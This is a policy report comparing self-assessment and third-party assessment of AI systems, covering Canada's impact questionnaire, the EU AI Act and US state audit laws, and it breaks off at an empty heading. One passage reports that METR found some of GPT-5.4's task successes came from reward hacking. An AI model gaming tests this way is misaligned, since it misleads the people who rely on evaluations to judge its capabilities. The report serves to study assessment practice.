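# Third-party and self-assessment of AI systems: who checks the developer's evidence, and how

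## Who assesses an AI system and what an assessment must show

An AI assessment is an attempt to find out what an AI system can do, whom it may harm, or whether the organisation behind it keeps its promises. Government departments fill in questionnaires about software they plan to use, auditors check hiring tools for bias, and AI companies and outside laboratories test new models for dangerous abilities. Buyers, regulators and the public rely on the results because few of them can examine a system themselves. But most of the evidence comes from the organisation that built or uses the system, which holds the model, the test logs and the record of what has gone wrong. Even if that organisation is honest, it has a lot of control over what others learn.

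### Insiders, customers and outsiders

In a self-assessment, the organisation that develops or uses a system examines it. A city that reviews its own use of a fraud-detection tool is assessing itself, even if it bought the tool elsewhere. A hospital that tests a supplier's diagnostic software before signing the contract is a customer checking a seller, and it wants to hear about faults. In a third-party assessment, the assessor (the person or body examining the system) neither develops nor uses it. Standards engineers call these first-party, second-party and third-party assessments. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of two international standards bodies, sets out this scheme for products of all kinds.

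Sources disagree on how to classify an outside assessor whom the developer pays. ISO/IEC classify by control, so a consultant who acts for the provider and under its direction still counts as first-party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, uses "third party" for ostensibly independent bodies engaged to do the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) is stricter and classes any assessor under contract to the developer as second-party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise reserves "third party" for regulators, journalists, non-profits and others whom the audited organisation has not hired.

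The choice of definition changes which assessors count as third parties. The outside assessors in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sign non-disclosure agreements with the company, so none of them is a third party under the no-contract definition. Writers on frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) mostly use the wide definition, under which a paid outsider can qualify, so a reader can't tell from the label "third-party" who paid for an assessment.

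### Kinds of check

An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what its operator is doing about it. A model evaluation is a narrower, scored test, such as a set of biology questions or a simulated computer network for the model to break into. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" only for a single test of this sort and "assessment" for the broader judgment, which may also draw on documents and interviews.

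An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and ends in a stated conclusion. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the criteria must exist before the audit begins, so no one can choose them after seeing the results. A document reviewer reads the developer's written argument and assesses whether the evidence in it supports the conclusion, and may never interact with the model.

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, process or person meets specified requirements. According to the Standards Portal of the American National Standards Institute, a manufacturer may test and inspect its own product and declare that it conforms, but may not certify it, so the term "self-certified" contradicts this definition.

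### From a claim to a published result

All of these checks follow the same steps. Someone makes a claim, and someone gathers evidence for it. A scoring rule turns the evidence into a result, an assessor draws a conclusion from the result, and someone publishes a version of the conclusion.

What counts as evidence depends on the claim. OpenAI distinguishes claims about what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities, claims about how well safeguards resist attack, and claims that one model outperforms another. A test that suits a comparison can be unsuitable for the other two kinds of claim. To compare models fairly, a tester holds the surrounding software and the budget constant, but a model that needs better tools to show its full ability will then look weaker than it is.

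ISO/IEC use "verification" for confirming claims about events that have already happened, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about future use is plausible. An assessor can verify that a model scored 4% on a test last March. For a claim about whether the model will help anybody do harm next year, the assessor can at most confirm that it is plausible.

Evidence may be test results, documents, logs, survey answers or statements. Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised a model's budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI, which reports the figure, concludes that such a score describes performance at that budget and should not be treated as the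 model's maximum.

An assessment's result can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the test. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from "reward hacking", in which a model earns credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work. When METR disallowed those successes, its estimate from the same answers fell to about 6 hours.

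An assessment's conclusion always goes somewhat beyond the score. A high score on a test about pathogens may reflect only knowledge of microbiology, so somebody has to argue that the test is relevant to weapons. The published conclusion also describes the system on a particular date, and the system keeps changing afterwards. For this reason, a presentation from NIST, the US government's standards institute, adds "What about assurances next week?" as a last question.

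### Five places to put a thumb on the scale

Someone controls each of five parts of an assessment: the scope, the evidence, the scoring, the publication and the payment. Who controls them can matter a lot even when nobody lies. Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and hires an outside firm to check.

The company sets the scope. It asks the firm to test the product that the public will use, with all its filters on, using written questions in English. The contract does not cover an unfiltered version that the company runs internally and that a thief might steal.

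The company also supplies the evidence. It has run 100 test tasks ten times each, and it hands over the scores with a sample of transcripts. It does not share an earlier run, in which the model had more time and better tools, because nobody asked for it.

The model succeeded in 40 of 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 4%. Those successes were spread over 34 of the 100 tasks, so it solved 34% of tasks at least once in ten tries. The company set its threshold for concern at 10% and counts by attempt, so the model passes. Both counts are correct, but which one fits depends on whether a real amateur could both try ten times and recognise the good answer among the bad ones, which the test did not examine.

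The firm's draft gives both numbers. The contract gives the company the right to approve anything the firm publishes, and the company prefers to issue its own summary, stating that an outside assessor has reviewed the tests and that the success rate was 4%, well below the threshold.

The company chose this firm over a rival that had proposed a slow laboratory study with volunteers, and it will decide next year whether to hire the firm again. The company never asks the firm to change a finding.

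Every sentence in the announcement is true, but a reader would still conclude that an outsider had tested whether a determined amateur could get help from the model, when nobody had tested this.

Real arrangements share some of these features. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could block publication of bad results. The paper also reports a concern that such conditions favour quick quantitative tests over slow studies of how people use a system.

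OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors must submit publications for the company's written approval, and the confidential material includes the outputs of unreleased models. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it cites reports that the testing organisations METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results.

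The extracts show that the company can block a report, but not that it has done so. Outsiders would struggle to tell, since a blocked report leaves no public trace. The payment rule addresses the most obvious problem, paying for a good result, but the hope of another contract could still influence an assessor. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the terms, because the public rarely sees them.

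Outside assessors can also bias a result. One who chooses the scope and scoring may give a simulated attacker far more money and time than any real attacker would have, which OpenAI warns can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. The same five questions apply to whoever controls the assessment.

### The case for letting developers assess themselves

Frontier developers do much of their safety testing in-house. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones.

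The main argument for self-assessment is that internal teams know how they built the system and how it behaves. An outsider who wants only to repeat one of their tests may need a nearly identical version of the model and a complete record of the procedure, including the exact prompts and marking scheme. The Frontier Model Forum admits that this is often hard to arrange.

One of OpenAI's own cases supports the point. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, the company wanted to know whether a malicious person could retrain it to a high level of biological or hacking ability. Testing this required large retraining experiments, which few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment or skill to run. OpenAI therefore ran the experiments itself and had outside assessors criticise the method over several weeks. It improved its procedure in response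 to some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected the others.

Speed and cost also favor internal assessment. Repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and designing new ones from outside can take more. The Frontier Model Forum adds that few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity, and that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality. An internal team can also test each new version as it appears, without negotiating a contract first.

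The remaining argument is confidentiality. Testers may need models with their safeguards removed, or details of safeguards that would help an attacker. The Forum would therefore give assessors only the information they need, and would protect training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already called such concerns justified, but warned that they can also give developers a motive to evade scrutiny. It proposed letting auditors see the private material under secure conditions.

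The Forum wants outside assessors for three jobs: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by other methods ("robustness"), and lending expertise that the developer lacks. The assessor normally chooses the method only in robustness work. An assessor who confirms results works within the developer's framework, and one who lends expertise helps to build that framework.

The Forum thinks that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. But developers usually measure that distance with their own tests. If those tests are too weak, a model close to the threshold will seem far from it and may get only targeted confirmation when it most needs independent methods.

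### The case against, and what each side takes for granted

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposing case on two grounds. Close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, so an honest internal group can miss what an outsider would notice. A developer must also judge whether its own product is too risky to release while competing on speed and market position, which puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their work or sign off early. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

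Brundage and colleagues offer some evidence for outside assessment. British and American government institutes, they point out, tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. They also cite the crashes of the 737 MAX, which Boeing had too much freedom to certify itself. The government tests are good evidence that outsiders find problems insiders miss, but little evidence of why insiders miss them. A shortage of ideas would explain it as well as a conflict of interest. The Boeing case bears more directly on incentives, but it comes from another industry.

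The two positions are mostly compatible because they partly address different questions. The Forum is mostly concerned with who is able to assess a system, and Brundage and colleagues with whose assessment an outsider has reason to believe.

The case for self-assessment depends on an internal team being able to report problems, and on the company acting on those findings and passing them on. This is plausible because a company that finds a fault early may avoid an expensive incident later. But that motive is weaker when the harm would take a long time to affect the company, would fall on strangers, or could not be traced to its cause.

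The case for outside assessors depends on their having enough access and being independent of the developer, and neither is guaranteed. Brundage and colleagues say that companies have good access but their statements lack credibility, while outsiders without conflicts of interest often lack access. The NIST presentation notes that a third party has no stake in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment. An outsider with limited access who wants a contract renewed may well learn less, and publish less, than a frank internal team. These problems have led to interest in grading audits by how much confidence they justify, as Brundage and colleagues do with their "AI Assurance Levels". They have also led to interest in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that these evaluators keep editorial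 control of what they publish.

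## How a self-completed questionnaire sets a system's impact level

In Canada's federal government, departments assess their own automated decision systems, and the result decides whether an outside expert must also review them. The rules come from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees how the government runs, and the civil servants in its Secretariat. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments built or bought after April 2020. It covers software of any complexity, from fixed rules to neural networks, that makes or supports a decision affecting somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they may enter the country or receive a benefit.

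Before a department deploys such a system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is an online questionnaire that produces an impact level from I to IV, which determines many of the department's other duties.

### Who fills it in

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible for the assessment. In its instructions for the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version), the Secretariat advises departments to use a team with several kinds of expertise. The department must also consult lawyers and privacy officials, but they work for the department too.

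The team completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, so that the department learns early which duties it will face, and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers describe the system as built. The department publishes the second version on the government's open-data website. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

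A department that bought its system may not know all the answers to the questionnaire. The Secretariat warns that licences and trade secrets can limit a department's ability to examine a supplier's product. Under the April 2023 text of the directive, a department that uses proprietary software must secure the government's right to test it, and to bring in outside auditors, when an audit or investigation requires this. The department may still depend on the developer's evidence when it completes the questionnaire.

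### From answers to a level

The 65 risk questions fall into six areas, and each answer adds a weighted number of points. Questions about data can add up to 55 points, those about effects on people and the environment 52, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8. The total, at most 169, is the raw impact score.

The other 41 questions produce a mitigation score of at most 77. Four of them concern consultations and are worth up to 10 points. The remaining 37 concern data quality, fair procedure and privacy, and are worth up to 67 points.

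The tool then combines the two scores:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, current score = raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% of its maximum or more, current score = 0.85 × raw impact score.

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. The table shows the boundaries between levels and some of the duties in the directive's April 2023 text.

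| Impact level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None required |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None required |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head (the department's top civil servant) |
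| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive in June 2025, so some details may have changed. Under the Secretariat's 2026 instructions, peer review and human involvement still increase with the level. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat's draft of those amendments, kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV and proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II.

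Because the tool adds points together, a system can do serious harm in one respect and still get a moderate total. Suppose a system gets every available point for its effects and for the type of decision, and none anywhere else. It scores 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. Yet the directive describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible and perpetual effects. The score determines the level even when it conflicts with the directive's description. This example is artificial, since a system with such effects would usually also get points for its data and design.

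### A system that drops a level

A hypothetical department plans to use software to accept or refuse applications for a disability benefit. The department's questionnaire answers give a raw impact score of 95, which is 56% of 169 and falls in Level III.

The mitigation score determines whether the system stays at that level. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the department needs at least 62 points to get a deduction. The deduction lowers the current score to 0.85 × 95 = 80.75, or 48%, which moves the system to Level II.

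Under the 2023 text, the department then no longer has to have a human make the final decision, build in specific points for human intervention, or get the deputy head's approval. It can also skip the staff training courses, the contingency plan in case the system fails, and the extra public documentation required at Level III. It must still get one expert to review the system, notify applicants that software is involved, and explain refusals to them. One point on the mitigation questions can therefore decide whether software may refuse someone a disability benefit without a person being involved.

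There is a reasonable case for giving some credit, because a system with good data, a record of its decisions and a working appeals process is probably safer than one without them, and the deduction gives departments a reason to invest in them. The way the tool gives the credit is harder to defend. The whole deduction comes at 80%, or 62 points, so a department with 61 points has a strong reason to find one more but no reason to go further. A department can also reach 62 without consulting anybody, since the other mitigation questions carry 67 points. Some points also reward steps that are compulsory at every level, such as giving people a way to challenge a decision.

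The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, and does so for raw scores of roughly 26–29%, 51–58% and 76–88%. Systems in about half of the Level IV range can therefore drop to Level III, where they no longer need a second reviewer or the Treasury Board's approval.

### Peer review

Someone with relevant expertise must review any system at Level II or above before launch. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer may come from a government body, a university, a civil society organisation, a private company or an advisory board that the Secretariat has specified. Reviewers need at least five years' experience, though the department may accept a mix of education and experience. Level IV requires at least two independent reports.

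The department chooses the reviewer, secures the funding, and writes the statement of work that sets the scope. It also checks the reviewer for conflicts of interest. The Secretariat considers payment for the review a possible conflict, which it addresses through disclosure and fair, documented fees, paid to the reviewer's institution where possible. It recommends choosing a reviewer from outside the department and warns that two departments that review each other's systems may look as if they have made a deal. If a conflict can't be mitigated, the department should choose another reviewer.

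Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* (December 2024 version), reviewers first check whether the department answered the questionnaire accurately, whether its documents support the answers, and whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level. If they do, the reviewer also considers whether the peer review requirement changes. If the assessment needs updating, the Secretariat tells reviewers to stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. An outside reviewer therefore has a real chance of getting a system's impact level raised.

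The rest of the checklist covers topics such as data quality, bias testing, privacy and security. Reviewers work mostly from documents the department supplies. They should get access to the model "where possible", but they need not reproduce its outputs. A reviewer can notice that the department never tested for bias, or that a document contradicts an answer. But a reviewer who only reads the report on a test may well miss a mistake in the test itself.

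The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launch. It may choose the summary for reasons of security, privacy or intellectual property, but must justify the choice. The department writes the summary in consultation with the reviewer. The full report includes a statement on whether the impact level is right and separates major problems from minor ones.

The assistant deputy minister considers the report and the department's response before the system launches. The Secretariat encourages departments to publish the response but does not require it. The reviewer has no veto, and the department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. A critical review can still embarrass the department, and at the higher impact levels it may influence whoever has to approve the system.

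### What reviews of the directive found

Departments published only five assessments between April 2019 and the review in 2022, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff paper by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies that does not represent the government's official view. They suggested several reasons for the low number: the directive applied only to systems developed or bought since April 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some departments may not have known about the directive.

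If the last explanation is right, some systems that needed an assessment never got one. A count of published assessments can't confirm this, because it doesn't show how many systems should have had one. The Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* reports that participants in the 2022 consultations asked for a public register of automated decision systems, which would have supplied the missing number. They also asked for stronger oversight and for better assessments that were easier to find.

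Other systems were not assessed because the directive originally covered only services to people outside the government. Bitar and colleagues cited media reports that the government had used automated tools to shortlist candidates for executive jobs in the public service. Those candidates had as much at stake as many benefit applicants, but nobody had to complete the questionnaire for the tools.

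The staff paper also described two problems with publication. The directive required departments to publish their assessments but set no deadline, so a department could wait until long after launch. It also did not require them to publish anything about peer reviews. The 2023 amendments fixed both problems and extended the directive to internal services. The Secretariat deserves credit, since its own staff had identified the problems and shared them for consultation.

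Breaking the rules can lead to consequences ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals. By the time of the third review, the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive. Departments may have been complying, or nobody may have been checking very hard, and the five published assessments gave little evidence either way.

In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and a summary of how the system meets the directive, and send the summary to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would monitor compliance and publish an annual overview. In *Progress on AI in government*, the Government of Canada describes the June 2025 amendments as strengthening senior-level accountability, and the 2026 instructions confirm that departments must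 approve their assessments. A named official who has to sign may read the answers more carefully. But a signed summary is still a self-assessment, and the Secretariat would need to check the evidence behind some of the summaries to know whether they were accurate.

### Who checks a Level I answer?

Peer review is the directive's main protection against wrong answers, and Level I systems don't get it. A system with a raw impact score of 48, or 28%, would be in Level II. If the department claims 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 40.8, or 24%, and the system drops to Level I. In the disability benefit example, a reviewer would still have checked the mitigation answers. Here the mitigation answers exempt the system from peer review, so an error in them is likely to go uncorrected.

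The instructions make underestimates more likely. When a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that hasn't investigated a danger scores lower than one that has investigated and found it. Suppose full answers would give a system 46 points, or 27%. If the department leaves four points' worth of risks unknown, the system scores 42, just under 25%, and needs no peer review.

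Choosing the highest option when a risk is unknown would give departments a reason to investigate it. This would be harsh at the start of a project, when much is undecided, but the department completes the questionnaire again before launch, when it should know the answers.

The people who complete the questionnaire have to judge how long a decision's effects last or how easily it can be reversed. They usually want the project to go ahead, so they may choose answers that lower the impact level without being dishonest. A higher level can mean that more approvals are needed, and peer review alone may take one to three months. The same problem arises in any scheme where an organisation's own classification decides how closely others examine it, including parts of the EU's system of risk classes and the Frontier Model Forum's proposal for targeted confirmation.

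Still, I wouldn't conclude that every system needs an outside reviewer.

Qualified experts are scarce, and many Level I systems probably make minor decisions that are easy to correct. Many of the questions, such as whether the system uses personal information, also have factual answers. Because the answers are published, a journalist or a trade union can challenge them, and a false answer is risky for the official who approved it.

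Publication works less well for answers that depend on documents the public can't see, such as the results of a bias test. The Secretariat is better placed to check those because it already oversees compliance, and departments must be ready to produce documentary evidence on request. If it examined a random sample of Level I assessments each year, it could estimate how often departments place their systems too low, with much less work than reviewing them all.

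## When the law accepts self-assessment and when it requires an outsider

Canada's directive governs one government's own software, while the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers private companies. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) does the conformity assessment itself, without an outside assessor. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale.

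### Which high-risk systems need a notified body

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be part of a product that already needs outside approval under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III of the Act, which has eight headings, from biometrics to the courts.

Article 43 then determines who assesses the system. Under the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI, the provider assesses the system alone. Under Annex VII, the provider must use a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments.

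| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
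| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law names, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The uses in the top row fall under internal control, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", according to the text of Article 43 that SpringLex reproduces. For biometric systems that the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

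The dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start in August 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the postponement significant. The European Commission had asked for more time largely because the technical standards were late. The Omnibus also amended Article 43. The European Commission's *Article 43* still shows the earlier wording, so details of the routes may have changed.

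Systems already on the market when the duties begin generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without a conformity assessment, as long as the provider makes no significant changes to its design.

### What the two routes involve

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* gives the steps the company must follow. The company's staff verify that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products) meets the Act's requirements. They examine the technical documentation to judge whether the software satisfies the rules on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy, and verify that the company designed the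 software as the documentation describes. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product, and keeps the paperwork for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

The company is checking documentation it wrote itself, and the Act lets it decide who does the checking. A compliance team with the power to delay a launch might catch many problems, but the engineers who wrote the documents would probably just approve their own work.

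Under the 2024 text of Annex VII, a notified body may have full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can demand more tests, and it must carry out its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It may ask for the trained model, including the parameters, but only when other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. These powers also apply when a notified body examines AI inside a regulated product.

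The provider chooses and pays the notified body, though the Act limits its ability to apply to several. The provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. A provider that fails the assessment cannot sell the system until it fixes the problem and passes. The same rule applies to a provider that fails its own internal control, but it does not have to tell anyone else about the failure.

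Neither route leads to a published report. But if an outside notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the CE mark, so a buyer can tell.

The EU relied on providers for a practical reason. According to the Act's preamble, existing certifiers know product safety, but AI poses different kinds of risk, so third-party assessment should be limited at first. This reasoning is sensible up to a point, since a certificate from a body that doesn't understand the system is worth little. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend the notified-body route to other Annex III uses later, after considering how well internal control works and whether the notified bodies could handle the extra work.

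It will be hard to find out how well internal control works, because a provider that assesses itself too leniently signs the same declaration as a careful one. The difference will show only if an authority inspects the system, or if somebody comes to harm and can trace the harm to the software.

How well the rule for biometrics works depends on the quality of the standards. If a standard fixes how to measure a face-recognition system's error rate and what rate is acceptable, an honest provider and a notified body should get much the same answer, and the outsider adds little. If a standard requires "appropriate" human oversight, the two could easily disagree, and a provider assessing itself would be deciding a question in which it has a stake.

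### Declaring that a listed system is not high-risk

A provider may also conclude that its system doesn't belong in the high-risk category at all. Article 6 permits this for an Annex III use if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
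- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgment.
- It only prepares the ground for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, is always high-risk. Software that ranks applicants would therefore almost certainly stay in the high-risk category, while software that files applications by job title could probably leave it.

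Cases in between are harder to classify. One example is a tool that highlights the parts of each CV that match the job advertisement. The provider could reasonably call this preparation, because a recruiter still reads the CV and decides. But a recruiter with 400 applications may open only those with plenty of highlighting, in which case the highlighting determines most of the rejections. The provider makes its judgment before the sale, when it may not know how customers will use the tool, and it avoids a lot of work if it decides the tool only does preparation.

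Canada's Level I has the same weakness, but it is more serious here because a provider that wrongly applies Article 6 avoids nearly all the high-risk duties, including the conformity assessment.

The Act provides some checks. The provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and show it to an authority on request. The 2024 text also makes the provider register the system in a public EU database, with a short summary of its reasons. An authority can overrule the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Worked examples of borderline tools in such guidelines would make a self-serving reading harder to defend. Registration will deter misclassification more if the authorities have the staff to read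 the entries.

### The user's impact assessment

Article 27 requires some customers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system, because providers can't foresee everything about how their customers will use it. The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover critical infrastructure or ordinary private employers, so the buyer of the applicant-ranking software usually doesn't have to do an assessment.

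The organisation describes how and for how long it will use the system, whom the system may affect, and what harm it could cause them. It also explains how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how those affected can complain. It then sends the results to a national authority.

The assessment resembles Canada's questionnaire, but it produces no score, and no answer, however alarming, sends it to an outside reviewer. The organisation therefore isn't tempted to keep its answers just below a threshold. It also means the organisation has to send the full document to only one outsider, the authority. Article 27 lets the organisation reuse the provider's existing impact assessment. This saves effort, but a city that relies on its provider's assessment learns little about the risks beyond what the provider chose to disclose.

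### Outside evaluators in the EU Code of Practice

The general-purpose models behind chatbots come under a different part of the Act. Providers of the most powerful ones, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, must evaluate their models and reduce "systemic" risks such as help with biological weapons. The Act doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluating. That expectation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Most large developers signed in 2025, but Meta declined.

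The Code's safety and security chapter calls for independent external evaluators to test a signatory's model, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models and good information security. The company chooses them and must give them enough access, information and time. The company sends its report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, and includes any evaluators' reports that confidentiality allows it to share. The public may get only a summary of the company's report.

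A signatory can go without external evaluators in two situations. One is when it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is hard to avoid while few organisations can do the work, but it gives signatories little reason to offer evaluators attractive terms.

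The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The company may show this partly with quick benchmark tests, and it must also have no sign of a difference that would raise the risk. Some exception makes sense, because companies would otherwise need a full outside evaluation every few weeks for minor updates. But the company's own tests then help decide whether outsiders test the model, which is also a problem with the Frontier Model Forum's targeted confirmation. The company must at least give the AI Office a justification for skipping the outside evaluation, which the Office can question.

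After a model's release, signatories to the Code should also give a suitable number of external evaluators free access to it, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They should not retaliate against those who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. This protection is valuable because these evaluators may choose questions that the company would not have asked.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on these models and evaluate them itself. Article 92 of the Act allows an evaluation when a company's documents don't show whether it has complied, or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, such as after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its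 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can then require safeguards or have the model withdrawn from the EU market.

As written, this is the strongest form of outside assessment in any of these laws, because the assessor doesn't need the company's consent or money. But it is meant for particular cases, not as a routine step before release. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The office may therefore have more systems to supervise with whatever testers it can recruit.

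### American state laws compared

In the United States, most of the binding rules for frontier developers are state laws. Illinois requires regular outside audits, California regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them, and New York removed an audit requirement from its law before the law took effect. The table compares the laws as signed.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act |
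|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Auditors who want a state designation | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | Large frontier developers |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The client | No audit required |
| What the auditor may see | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | Not specified | Not specified, but the report must list gaps in access | Not applicable |
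| What is published | A summary and a redacted audit report | Criteria for designation, but no audit results | Details of the auditor, but no audit results | The developer's own summaries of its risk assessments |
| What follows a bad finding | Nothing automatic, though the Attorney General may sue over violations | Nothing automatic, though a court may consider the audit | Nothing for the client | No audit finding, but penalties for violations |

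### What an Illinois auditor checks

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only AI law in the country with such a requirement, but New York City also has a law requiring bias audits of hiring tools.

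Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first meets these conditions, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the company to publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and handles "catastrophic" risks, meaning risks that a single incident involving its model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company must also describe how it uses third parties to assess these risks, and say in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators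 were involved. It could presumably report that they were not involved at all. Illinois therefore requires an outsider to check the company's compliance but does not require outside testing of the model.

In the earlier biological weapons example, the model passed because it succeeded in 4% of attempts, below the company's 10% threshold, although it solved 34% of the tasks at least once. If the company's published framework includes that threshold and way of counting, an auditor could correctly find that the company followed it. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 10% is a sensible threshold. The company may also raise the threshold if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

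The same section of the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. An audit of compliance with the section covers this prohibition too, so an auditor who saw both success rates could ask whether an announcement that mentioned only the 4% was misleading. An auditor who wanted to avoid a dispute could instead check only whether the required documents exist.

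The law also requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. This may be the most useful part of the report, because a company can write a good framework quickly, but a record of its safety chief delaying a product is harder to fake.

### Access, redaction and penalties in Illinois

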